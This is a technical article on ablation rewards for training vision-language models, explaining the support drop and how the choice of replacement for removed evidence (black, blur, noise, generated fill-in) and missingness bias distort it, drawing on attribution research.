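# Choosing what stands for missing evidence when a reward is computed by ablating a model's inputs

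## Scoring an answer by removing part of the input

Ablation means removing or overwriting part of an input to see how the output changes. An ablation reward is a training signal that goes up when removing part of a model's input makes its answer less likely. An answer based on evidence should become less likely without that evidence. If a model's answer to a question about a photograph is just as likely without the photograph, the photograph probably had little influence on the answer.

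Researchers cannot physically delete pixels from an image, so they substitute placeholders such as black pixels, as Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) point out in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*. They could also use blur, noise, an average or a different picture. Any replacement has its own effects on the model, and those effects end up in the reward.

### Training on answers that a rule can check

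Much of the work on ablation rewards concerns vision-language models, which take an image and text as input and write text in reply. In a typical one, a vision encoder turns patches of the image into lists of numbers, a projector converts those lists into the format the language model uses for words, and the language model writes the reply one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, given the image and question. Reinforcement learning researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers given an input.

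Reinforcement learning from checkable answers needs questions with known answers and a rule that compares the model's answer with the known one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes the best-known case. The model wrote 16 responses to each mathematics problem. One rule checked whether the final answer was right and another checked the format, but nothing graded the reasoning.

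The algorithm behind this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of responses to one question and scores each. A response's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive advantages somewhat more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, within limits on how far one step can move the model. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) samples five responses per image question and gives half a point each for a correct answer and the right format. If all five have the right format and three are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +0.82 and the wrong ones −1.22.

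A policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that when all or none of the samples solve the problem, every advantage is zero. This is common on easy questions. A policy that is right 90% of the time gets every answer right in 59% of groups of five.

### What correctness leaves out

Suppose a model is shown a photograph of a toy car from below and asked, "How many wheels does the toy car have?" Two sampled responses both end in "4", but one depends on the four wheels in the picture and the other on the fact that cars have four wheels. Only the first is grounded, meaning that it depends on the evidence that justifies it rather than on habit, guesswork or irrelevant context. A correctness reward gives both responses the same score.

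*Evidence-RL* (2026) makes this point with a very similar pair of "4" answers and supports it with a short information-theoretic argument. If a reward depends only on the question and the answer, it carries no information about which responses with the same question and answer came from the image. A better judge of the text doesn't help, because an answer given out of habit can read the same as one based on the image.

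That argument applies only to responses that share an answer. Over a whole training set, a correctness reward can favor using the image if answering from habit is wrong often enough. Ye and colleagues built tasks of that kind and got large improvements from correctness and format rewards alone. But on ordinary geometry questions, a small model trained on gray canvases improved about half as much as it did when trained on real images.

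*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of generated images. One image in each pair was normal and the other had an unusual number of some part, such as a car with six wheels. The models' mean accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 97.5% on the altered ones. In 77% of their errors on altered images, the models gave the usual number for that object. On a normal image the usual number is also correct, so a correctness reward reinforces recall as readily as counting.

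Lucky guesses can also earn reward. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) reran GPT-6 Astra on 522 visual tasks with the images and other media removed. The model scored 6.6%, compared with 53.6% when the media were included. In three attempts per task without the media, it passed 67 tasks at least once but only 4 every time, mostly by guessing correctly on questions with two possible answers. Each of those lucky passes would have earned full reward in training. On other benchmarks, models can answer many more questions without seeing the images. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) found that four frontier models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when given no images. The size of the problem depends on the questions, and a trainer can't assume it is small for a given training set.

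### The support drop

An ablation reward adds the missing comparison. The trainer takes an answer that the policy gave, makes an ablated copy of the input, and asks how probable the same answer is under each. The support drop is

s = log p(answer | input) − log p(answer | ablated input).

A log-probability, the logarithm of a probability, is 0 for a certain answer and becomes more negative as the answer becomes less likely. Logarithms turn ratios into differences, so the support drop measures the factor by which the answer's probability fell. With natural logarithms, a drop of 0.69 means the probability halved, and 1.10 means it fell to a third. A negative drop means the answer became more likely.

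Here is the toy car again, with invented numbers:

| Input | Probability of "4" | Log-probability | Support drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photograph | 0.90 | −0.105 | |
| Blurred photograph | 0.85 | −0.163 | 0.06 |
| Black image | 0.30 | −1.204 | 1.10 |

Every row uses the same model, photograph and answer. If the reward is proportional to the drop, choosing black instead of blur makes the reward for this answer about nineteen times as large.

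If the trainer scores the bare text "4" given only the image and the question, the two "4" responses get the same drop, because the drop depends on the policy and the text, not on the reasoning that led to each answer. To separate the responses, the trainer has to either score the reasoning along with the answer or condition the answer's probability on that reasoning.

Some methods compare whole distributions of answers instead of single answers, using KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, write it as an expected log-ratio, which is the average, over answers drawn from the first distribution, of the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second. When the first distribution comes from the full input and the second from the ablated one, that log-ratio is the support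 drop, so the KL divergence is the average support drop over the answers that the policy would give to the full input. In the toy-car example, counting everything other than "4" as a single alternative, the KL divergence is 0.79 for the black image and 0.01 for the blurred one. It has no upper limit, because the support drop for an answer keeps growing as the answer's probability under the ablated input approaches zero. If the black image lowered the probability of "4" to 0.003, the drop for that answer would be 5.7.

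(GRPO usually includes a different KL term, a penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference model, often an earlier copy of itself. That penalty compares two models on one input. An ablation reward compares one model on two inputs.)

A trainer can use the support drop in either of two places. As a scalar reward, it is a finished number. The trainer adds it to the correctness score or multiplies the two, GRPO ranks the sampled responses by the result, and no gradient flows through the number itself. *Evidence-RL*, which compares the drop for one image region with the drops for control regions, works this way. As a loss term, the drop is something that training differentiates. Its gradient is

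∇ log p(answer | input) − ∇ log p(answer | ablated input),

so a training step that increases the drop acts directly on the policy's probabilities under both inputs. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning*, use a loss term of this sort, a KL divergence between the answers to an image and to a heavily masked copy. Shah and colleagues draw the same line between reward and loss for the penalty that ties a policy to its reference model. "Ablation reward" here covers both uses.

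### Where a drop comes from

The black image is meant to lower the probability of "4" by hiding the wheels, but the question still mentions a toy car, and toy cars have four wheels. Suppose that a policy lacking only the picture would give "4" a probability of 0.80 (also an invented number). The lost evidence then accounts for log(0.90/0.80), or 0.12, of the drop. The remaining 0.98 is an artifact of the replacement itself. *Evidence-RL* splits the effect of a replacement in much the same way, into a term for the missing evidence and a term for whatever else the replacement disturbed.

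One source of artifacts is that a model has seen few images with black rectangles, so its reaction to such an off-distribution input may have little to do with what the rectangles cover. Sridhar and colleagues show this in an image classifier for brain scans. The classifier correctly reports a tumor on the full scan, but when the researchers black out irrelevant areas, its prediction flips to "healthy". Lost evidence can't explain the change, because the tumor is still visible. Across many scans the errors lean toward "healthy", and this kind of systematic shift is called missingness bias. A support drop computed on that scan would wrongly indicate that the answer "tumor" depends on the irrelevant areas. The classifier is much simpler than a vision-language model, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but it would distort the score in the same way.

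A replacement can also act as a signal. Even when a model is familiar with blank frames, one may still indicate something, such as a failed upload or a dead camera. In *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control*, de Curtò, Plasencia and colleagues (2026) used a vision-language model to steer a simulated rover. The model chose STOP on 81.6% of steps with real images and on all 5,000 steps with blank ones. A support drop computed against those blanks would be negative for STOP and large for every other action, whatever obstacles were in view. In another of their tests, one model failed to give a readable action on 54 of 144 blank frames, compared with 1 of 144 real ones. Among the readable actions, they found no effect of the blank frames on which action the model chose.

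Refusals work the same way in question answering. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model questions with an all-black image in place of the right one, and the model declined to answer in about 27% of cases. Any probability that moves to "I can't see an image" comes from the substantive answers, grounded or not. Asadi and colleagues found a related effect without any replacement image. Models scored markedly worse when the prompt said the image was missing and asked for a guess than when the researchers left it out without telling the model. The image was absent both times, so the difference must come from how the prompt presented its absence.

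A black frame can be both rare and meaningful, so strangeness and signal overlap in practice. Distinguishing them is still useful because they have different remedies. Training a model on many black frames should make them less strange, but it could also make them a more reliable cue.

Even the part of the drop that comes from lost information can mislead. Alzahrani and colleagues found that the habit of giving the usual number barely weakened when they replaced the object's name in the question with a general word, such as "animal" for "parrot". Recognizing the object in the picture seems to trigger the habit. If so, blacking out the whole picture removes the trigger along with the parts to count, and an answer given purely from habit can show a large support drop.

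The small drop under blur is also hard to interpret. The wheels may still have been visible, in which case the 0.06 drop is not evidence against the answer. Or they may have been hidden, and the model relied on its priors. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models do not uniformly abstain even when blur makes object outlines indistinguishable. The accuracy of its three models fell by 12 to 28 percentage points between sharp images and the strongest blur. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) likewise found that accuracy fell disproportionately little under heavy corruption.

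If every response in a group faces the same ablated input, GRPO cancels any artifact that lowers all their scores equally, because it subtracts the group's average. For example, a tendency to decline to answer on black frames affects "4" and "6" alike, so it may do little harm. A bias toward one particular answer doesn't cancel, and dividing by the standard deviation can even magnify it. In a group where every answer is correct, even tiny differences in support drop determine the whole ranking.

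So a trainer needs to know which replacements produce drops that come mostly from lost evidence. This is difficult because nobody can directly measure the 0.80 in the toy-car example, the probability that "4" would have if the picture were merely missing. Every way of querying the model without the evidence either substitutes something else or leaves a gap that the model may react to.

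## Choosing what the replacement should stand for

Since at least 2017, researchers have argued about what should stand in for a missing input, mostly in work on attribution. An attribution method takes one output of a model, such as an image classifier's score for "goldfinch", and gives each input feature (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) a number for how much it raised or lowered that output. The simplest method, occlusion, ablates one feature at a time and measures the change in the output. If the output is an answer's log-probability, the amount it falls is the support drop for that feature.

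Another method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from a replacement image to the real one and adds up how much each pixel contributes to the change in output. The pixels' scores always sum to the output for the real image minus the output for the replacement. When the output is a log-probability, that total is the support drop for the whole image. Much of what attribution researchers have learned about replacements therefore applies to ablation rewards, although an ablation reward uses the total itself rather than dividing it among the pixels.

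Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* that a standard network needs a replacement for any removed input unless it is retrained. *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), a study of attribution in climate science, calls attribution without a stated reference point "an ill-defined task", even for very simple models. If so, a more capable policy won't solve the problem.

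### The drop in a linear model

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of its features plus a constant:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + c.

Now overwrite feature i with the value bᵢ. Every other term stays the same and cancels, so the drop is

wᵢxᵢ − wᵢbᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − bᵢ).

Ancona and colleagues prove the case where bᵢ is zero and illustrate it with two investments. After ten years, each dollar in the first becomes $1.05 and each dollar in the second becomes $10. Someone puts $100,000 in the first and $1,000 in the second. Compared with investing nothing, the first contributes $105,000 and the second $10,000. If the comparison is instead with a neighbor who also put $100,000 in the first but nothing in the second, the first contributes nothing and the second still contributes $10,000. Both calculations are correct, but they measure contributions against different baselines.

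The formula also shows that evidence identical to its replacement gets zero reward, however large its weight. This is true of nonlinear models too, because overwriting a feature with the value it already has leaves the input unchanged.

The toy car's tires are nearly black, with a brightness of 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Suppose the log-probability of "4" depends linearly on the brightness of the tire area, with a weight of −4, so that a darker area makes "4" more likely. Painting the tires black gives a drop in log-probability of −4 × (0.1 − 0) = −0.4. The answer becomes *more* likely, and an ablation reward would count that against the tires. Suppose also that the pale car body has a brightness of 0.9 and a weight of +1. Painting it black gives a drop of 0.9. The body gets a larger reward than the tires, although the answer depends four times as strongly on the tires.

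Here is the tire area under each of the common replacements. The numbers are invented, except for 0.45, which is roughly the average brightness of the photos in ImageNet, a large collection.

| Replacement | Average brightness placed over the tires | Average drop |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | −0.4 |
| Mean color | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Blur | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Uniform noise | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Gaussian noise around the original | 0.1 | 0 |
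| Most distant image | 1 | 3.6 |
| Training photos | 0.45 | 1.4 |
| Generated fill-in: new tires | 0.1 | 0 |
| Generated fill-in: bare floor | 0.7 | 2.4 |

A real network also responds to edges and shapes, so a black rectangle over the tires would usually do more than this. But the effect occurs in real networks too. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020), an article in the journal Distill, applied integrated gradients to an image classifier, using black as the replacement, and the black parts of a killer whale got no credit for the answer "killer whale".

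### What each replacement assumes

**Black or zero.** A replacement has to be a possible input, so Ancona and colleagues consider it unavoidable that a placeholder can be confused with a real reading of the same value. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of a medical model that uses blood sugar. Zero is meant to stand for "not measured", but the model treats it as a fatally low level. If a patient's reading really were zero, the attribution method would give blood sugar no importance.

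Ancona and colleagues still consider zero "reasonable, although arbitrary", because many classifiers give scores near zero for every class when the input is all zeros. That defense is weaker for a policy, whose answer probabilities must sum to 1 and which can strongly favor one answer even on an all-zero input. For example, the model steering a simulated rover chose STOP on every blank frame.

Zero also doesn't always mean black, because image models usually subtract an average from each color channel and divide by the standard deviation before processing a picture. *Mask What Matters* (2026), a paper on hallucinated objects in vision-language models, gives the value of pure black after this step as −mean/standard deviation. Writing zeros at that point inserts the average color instead. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) makes the same point about climate data, where zero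 often means the long-term average, and adds that methods with no explicit reference have a hidden one.

**Mean color.** Replacing part of an input with a mean measures how the input differs from a typical one. This often makes sense for a single measurement, such as temperature, but less so for pictures, because a flat gray rectangle is average in color but otherwise unusual. There are also several means to choose from. *Hide and Seek* (2026) fills regions with ImageNet's average color, while *Mask What Matters* uses the average of the image itself, which leaves a green patch in a mostly green photograph.

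*Inpainting Insights* (2026) tried eight such fills on a photograph of a band-aid, including black and various averages of the region, its neighbors, the image border and the whole image. The band-aid did not rank as the most important part with any of them. The paper gives two general reasons for such failures: the fill can resemble what it covers, which a different color might fix, or the outline of the filled region can give away its contents, whatever the color.

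**Blur.** Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it, which matches most people's idea of an image with information missing. Wherever the picture is smooth, bᵢ is close to xᵢ and the drop is small, so blur favors fine detail. A region's average color usually survives even a strong blur, as *Hide and Seek* notes about its own blur. "What color is the car?" would remain easy to answer, while "What is the license number?" would become hard. A reward based on blur would therefore be higher for reading text than for recognizing colors, even if the policy relied on the image equally for both.

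**Uniform noise** gives each pixel a random value from the whole valid range. Each value is drawn independently, whereas neighboring pixels in photographs are closely related, so the result looks like television static. In any one draw, some pixels will land close to their original values, so researchers average over many draws. In a linear model, the average output is the same as the output for medium gray, so any advantage of noise over gray has to come from a real network's nonlinear response to static.

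Gaussian noise around the original adds random, usually small amounts to the existing pixels, so the picture is still there underneath. In a linear model the drops average out to zero (ignoring values cut off at black or white), so any average drop in a real network reflects its sensitivity to that amount of noise. *Hide and Seek* has a variant that generates noise and then blurs it, which leaves neither static nor the original colors.

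The **most distant image** moves each pixel to whichever end of the range is farther away, so dark pixels become white and bright ones become black. Every pixel changes, but the result is a harsh photographic negative in which a car is still recognizable. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* objects that this image doesn't represent missing information, because it contains so much information about the original.

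**Training examples.** Expected gradients replaces the image with many real training images and averages the resulting scores. This assumes that an unknown pixel would have come from the same distribution as the training data. In a linear model, the average equals the score from using the mean color. A real network can react quite differently because it receives actual photographs rather than a flat patch. The drawback is that every photograph shows something specific. If a picture of a dog replaces the toy car, the policy's answer to the wheel question depends on how it handles questions about absent objects.

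**Generated fill-in.** An image generator can fill the removed region with plausible content based on the rest of the picture. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) recommends this because the result still resembles the images the model was trained on. Generated fill-in worked on the band-aid photograph after all eight color fills had failed.

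Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, formally describe two ways to replace missing features. One draws them without regard to the rest of the input, and the other draws them given what is still visible. The two give the same result only if the features are independent, which neighboring pixels aren't. Using a patch from a random training photograph is an example of the first method, and a generated fill-in approximates the second.

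If the wheels are removed from the picture of the toy car, a generator that fills the hole based on the rest of the picture will probably paint wheels again. The ablated image then supports "4" about as well as the original did, so the drop is close to zero even if the policy counted the original wheels. That result is right for a trainer who wants to know what the wheel area adds to the rest of the picture, but not for one who wants to know whether the policy used it. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021) raise a related concern in *GANMEX*, that attributions based on a ready-made generator reflect the generator more than the classifier.

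### No information or a different fact

A generator could also paint a six-wheeled car. The car would look realistic enough, but it would no longer represent missing information because it would give the policy different information.

The toy-car numbers show how much this matters. Losing the evidence accounted for a drop of only 0.12. Shown six wheels, a policy that counts might lower the probability of "4" from 0.90 to 0.05, a drop of 2.89. A policy that goes by habit might still give it 0.85, a drop of 0.06. So even a perfect "no information" replacement pays little for an answer that was likely anyway, however carefully the policy counted. A different fact separates counting from habit much better. But someone has to choose the fact, and the size of the drop depends on that choice. (A counterfactual pair makes the same comparison with two natural inputs.)

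Shih and colleagues make the choice explicit by explaining why a classifier calls something an apple *and not an orange*. They use a generated image that looks realistic, stays close to the original apple, and is classified as an orange. Both fruits are round, so they attribute the label to color, not shape. If the alternative were a banana, shape would matter too.

*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to medicine, starting from cases where the sign of disease is that something is missing. In manometry, which records pressure in the esophagus, low values can mean that the normal muscle contractions are absent. Replacing the readings with zeros then imitates the disease, so the attribution vanishes where it should be largest.

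Their remedy is a stricter standard called semantic missingness. The ordinary standard requires only that the replacement give the classifier no evidence for the disease. Semantic missingness also requires it to be a realistic scan and to stay close to the patient's own. In practice, they generate a healthy version of each scan, using either a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses and rebuilds images, or a diffusion model, which builds them by removing noise. They then measured how much of the attribution from integrated gradients fell outside the area marked as diseased:

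| Replacement | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 85% | 92% | 65% |
| Blur | 89% | 87% | 81% |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% |
| 50 random training scans | 83% | 92% | 75% |
| 50 random healthy scans | 82% | 92% | 74% |
| Generated healthy scan (VAE) | 72% | 88% | 61% |
| Generated healthy scan (diffusion) | 75% | 85% | 60% |

Random healthy scans did much worse than generated ones on manometry and brain scans, so matching the replacement to the individual patient seems to help. But most of the attribution fell outside the marked area in every case. The measure is also imperfect because the marks show where the disease is, and the classifier may have used something else.

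Geiger and colleagues took an attribution map, removed the scores outside the area marked as diseased, and overwrote image pixels in order of the remaining scores. If the classifier relied on the diseased area, its confidence should have fallen quickly, but it didn't on any of the three datasets. Either the classifier was using information from elsewhere, or its reaction to the unnatural pixels outweighed the effect of the lost evidence. The researchers couldn't tell which from this experiment, so they declined to use ablation tests to measure faithful attribution in their setting.

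Semantic missingness is also easier to define for some questions than for others. The natural alternative to a scan with a tumor is the same scan without one. A question about a car's color or number of wheels has no natural alternative, so a trainer would have to pick one of many other answers.

### The search for a best replacement

Direct comparisons have not identified a best replacement. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* used each replacement to rank the pixels of 1,000 images, then overwrote the top-ranked pixels and measured how fast the classifier's score fell. Uniform noise and training images did best overall, though the article does not name a best choice. Blur did equally well when the test also overwrote pixels with blur, which suggests that a replacement can do well partly because it matches the test.

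Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021), in *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, ran a similar test on five tabular datasets, on subjects such as spam, credit card fraud and criminal records. They combined six kinds of replacement with four attribution methods. Averages over training data, Gaussian noise, constants and blur generally did well. Uniform noise and the most distant input often did little better than a random ranking. For uniform noise, this is nearly the opposite of the result on images. They suggest that uniform noise produces implausible values in tables whose columns have very different distributions. Constants may have done well partly because the researchers had rescaled the continuous columns so that zero was the average.

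Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) propose a rule for choosing the replacement in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*. For a model that sorts inputs into two classes, the best replacement should be the closest point to the input that lies within the range of the training data and gives each class a probability of 0.5. Their algorithm moves an example toward randomly chosen examples of whichever class the model currently rates less likely, until the two probabilities are equal.

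They tested the rule only with integrated gradients and synthetic data, ranging from points with two features to simulated brain images. Replacements that followed the rule gave only positive attributions, while distant ones gave both positive and negative ones. This agrees with their theory, but it is weak evidence that the attributions are more accurate on real data.

For an ablation reward the rule has a more basic problem. If the trainer always picks an ablated input that gives the answer a probability of 0.5, the support drop becomes

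log p(answer | input) − log 0.5 = log p(answer | input) + 0.69.

The reward now depends only on the policy's confidence in its answer given the full input, so it contains no information about the evidence. Integrated gradients doesn't have this problem, because it only needs to divide the total among the features. A reward built on *FRInGe* (2026), which avoids choosing a replacement image by defining the reference point by the model's output distribution, would have the same problem.

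In recent work, researchers have largely stopped looking for a neutral replacement. Sarpong and Commey, whose survey draws on 105 works, conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* advises choosing the reference deliberately. For a trainer, this means first deciding whether the reward should measure what the evidence adds to a guess, what it adds to the rest of the input, or how the answer responds to a different fact.

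### Picking the replacement that scores best

Another response to the lack of a single best replacement is to choose whichever scores highest on the evaluation metric. *BEE* (Barkan, Elisha and colleagues, 2024) presents an attribution method that learns which replacements suit a given metric. It chooses among constants, blur, uniform noise, Gaussian noise and training examples, and applies them to a network's internal activations instead of the input pixels. During training, it makes an attribution map with one of them, scores the map on the metric and becomes more likely to choose the types that score well. For a new image, it draws eight replacements by default and keeps the map with the best score. It beat all the earlier methods in the paper's comparison on all eight metrics.

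The best replacement depended on the metric. On a metric that removes the most important pixels first and gives higher scores when the model's confidence falls quickly, uniform noise produced the best map in 51% of cases and Gaussian noise in 19%. On another, which counts how often confidence rises when the map is used to mask out the unimportant parts, Gaussian noise was best in 56% of cases and uniform noise in 33%. Scores also kept improving as the number of draws per image grew. With the same classifier, going from 4 draws to 64 raised the share of images with increased confidence from 45% to 56%.

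This is a reasonable way to build an attribution method, because the metric tests every map by the same procedure, whichever replacement produced it. A trainer who tries several replacements and keeps the one with the largest support drop has no such check, because the replacement is part of the score. Suppose that several replacements all hide the evidence completely, so that each drop is the sum of the same evidence term e and an artifact aₖ that differs between replacements. The largest drop is then

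e + the largest aₖ.

Picking the maximum adds no information about the evidence and always selects the largest artifact. In the toy-car example, it would select black over blur, although most of the drop under black is artifact. Averaging over the replacements gives e plus the average artifact, which is better but still wrong unless the artifacts cancel. Trying out replacements is fine if the trainer compares them on a measure the replacement can't inflate, such as the trained policy's accuracy on unaltered photographs where the usual answer is wrong.

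## Checking how the model reacts to the replacement

A model may not react to a replacement the way the trainer intended. Part of the drop in support may come from the strangeness of the input rather than the missing evidence, so the trainer has to measure the model's reaction.

Researchers have the same problem when they test attribution methods by overwriting the highest-ranked pixels. They mostly study image and text classifiers, so their results are a better guide to what can go wrong with a replacement than to how large the effect will be in a vision-language model.

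### Retraining on ablated inputs

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a replacement is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. They demonstrated this with ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier that classifies 76.68% of ImageNet pictures correctly. When they overwrote a random 90% of the pixels with the average color, the model's accuracy fell to 0.5%. They then trained new networks of the same design from scratch on pictures overwritten in this way, and those networks reached 63.53% accuracy on test pictures with the same treatment.

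The remaining tenth of the pixels held enough information to classify most of the pictures. The original network lost 76 percentage points of accuracy, while a network trained on such pictures lost only 13, so most of the original network's loss came from its inability to use those pixels.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), builds on this result. It overwrites the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest in every training and test image, trains new networks on the modified images and measures their accuracy. If accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the overwritten pixels held useful information.

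Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is no longer the one the attribution method was explaining. Their own artificial example shows how much this can matter. They generated data with 16 features, of which only 4 carried a signal about the label, and all 16 shared a source of noise. When they removed the 12 features without a signal first, the original linear classifier's accuracy fell quickly, while retrained classifiers lost no accuracy until all 12 were gone.

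They count the quick fall as an error in the test without retraining. But a least-squares classifier gives those 12 features nonzero weights, because it can use them to estimate and subtract the shared noise. The original classifier did depend on them, and the retrained ones learned to classify without them. Retraining therefore measures what information the input contains, and can't show what this particular policy depends on, which an ablation reward has to measure.

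Retrained accuracy also depends on the shape of the removed area. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed pixels from bird photographs in two ways, neither using any knowledge of the model. Retrained networks reached 71% accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, but 28% when a single random rectangle of the same area was removed. With 90% removed, the accuracies were 62% and 5%. The masking ratio alone is therefore a poor measure of how much evidence is left.

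This lets an attribution method improve its ROAR score without describing the model any better. Song and colleagues smoothed attribution maps with a Gaussian filter, which makes the removed areas more block-like. In 76 of 81 comparisons, the retrained networks' accuracy fell, which counts as a better score. Smoothing uses only the map, so it can't add information about the model.

They also give a two-pixel example where the label equals the first pixel. A map that depends on the model sometimes highlights the second pixel instead, and removing that pixel leaves the label readable. A map that always highlights the first pixel gets a perfect score even though it has no connection to the model.

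### Missingness bias

A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 slides small filters across a picture, so it needs a complete rectangle of pixels. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out small square patches in ImageNet pictures. The network classified a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches they covered. Across many pictures, its predictions were concentrated in a few categories unrelated to the pictures, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Jain and colleagues named this effect missingness bias.

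"Crossword puzzle" is a fairly reasonable label for a picture covered in black squares, and the network seems to classify the pattern of the mask instead of what remains visible. Its predictions changed quickly even when the researchers covered the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was covered, the new predictions were mostly unrelated to the original ones. Filling the patches with the average color, a single random color or a random color for each pixel gave similar results. Blur caused less bias, but the researchers could still roughly make out what fully blurred pictures showed.

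A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into patches, turns each into a token labeled with its position, and lets the tokens exchange information through a mechanism called attention. It can handle any number of tokens, so Jain and colleagues deleted the tokens for the removed patches without replacing them. A vision transformer of about the same size as the ResNet-50 mostly kept its original predictions even with large parts of the picture missing. When a prediction did change, the new category was usually related to the old one. Blacking out patches caused more bias in the transformer than deleting tokens did, but much less than blacking them out caused in the ResNet-50.

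The bias can make an ablation test useless. LIME, a common attribution method, covers random sets of patches to estimate how much each one matters. When Jain and colleagues covered the patches that LIME ranked highest for the ResNet-50, its predictions changed about as fast as when they covered random patches. A support drop from such a network would be roughly as large for irrelevant areas as for the evidence. Training the network on pictures with half the patches blacked out fixed the problem. The transformer with deleted tokens behaved much the same with or without such training.

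Many vision-language models use a vision transformer as their encoder, so a trainer could delete patches from the input too. The trainer would have to delete them before the encoder's attention layers, because afterward the neighboring tokens may already contain information about the deleted patches. But using a transformer doesn't rule out bias. The brain-scan classifier of Sridhar and colleagues is a vision transformer, and its prediction flipped from "tumor" to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant areas.

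### Putting a number on the bias

Sridhar and colleagues measure missingness bias as a KL divergence:

bias = Σ q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)],

where p(y) is the share of full inputs for which the model's top prediction is y, q(y) is the same share for ablated inputs, and the sum runs over all classes.

Suppose a classifier predicts "tumor" for half of the full scans and "healthy" for the other half. After random patches turn black, it predicts "healthy" for 90% of the same scans. The bias is

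0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37.

If it predicted "healthy" for 74% of the ablated scans, the bias would be 0.12, and at 56% it would be 0.007.

Jain and colleagues instead used entropy to measure how evenly predictions spread over the classes. If the predictions on full inputs are spread equally over all classes, the KL divergence equals the entropy lost, so the two measures agree.

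The formula compares only totals, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If black patches turn 30 "tumor" predictions into "healthy" and 30 "healthy" predictions into "tumor", the bias is zero even though 60 predictions changed.

It can also give a nonzero bias for a model that reacts perfectly. Suppose that 60% of toy cars in a dataset have four wheels and 40% have six. With the picture blacked out, an ideal model would give "4" a probability of 0.6, so its top answer would always be "4" and the formula would give log(1/0.6), or 0.51. Averaging the model's probabilities instead of counting its top answers solves this. The ideal model's average for "4" is 0.6 both with and without the picture, so the bias is zero. More generally, removing information should make an ideal model less certain about individual cases without changing its average probability for each answer.

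If a policy sometimes refuses to answer on black frames but never does on real images, p is zero for refusals and the KL divergence is infinite. A trainer should therefore report the refusal rate separately.

### How text models react

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with part of the case for retraining. They argue that a drop in a single trained model's confidence is unambiguous, because replacing part of the input changed the output, and that a model trained on such inputs would be a different model. They instead object to unfamiliar inputs because a model's reaction to them depends on accidents of training, such as the random starting weights.

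One example is BERT, a language model, trained to judge whether single words are positive or negative. If each word is ablated by replacing it with a special mask token, every ablated input is that same token, which never appeared in the sentiment training data. BERT's output for it therefore depends largely on the starting weights and the training settings.

In an invented example, two training runs produce models that learned the same thing about the word "superb", and both give "positive" a probability of 0.95 for it. When the mask token replaces the word, one model happens to give "positive" 0.5 and the other 0.9, so the support drop is 0.64 for the first and 0.05 for the second. Hase and colleagues call explanations that vary in this way socially misaligned, because people expect explanations to describe what the model learned from data.

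They then compared five ways of removing random tokens (words or word pieces) from text, using BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa. The tasks were judging the sentiment of movie reviews and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens and used accuracy as a sign of how familiar the ablated text was to the model.

| Method | What happens to a removed token | Result without special training |
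|---|---|---|
| Attention mask | The model stays the same, but its other tokens can't attend to this one | Among the best two |
| Mask token | A special token takes its place | Among the best two |
| Slice out | The text becomes shorter | Up to 4.7 points below the attention mask for RoBERTa on reviews |
| Zero vector | Zeros replace the token's internal representation | Up to 10.5 points below the mask token for BERT on reviews |
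| Marginalize | A language model fills the gap in several ways, and the predictions are combined | Often more than 10 points below the best method |

Mask tokens may have done well because both models saw many of them in their original training. Text-generating language models usually have no equivalent, so the result may not apply to them.

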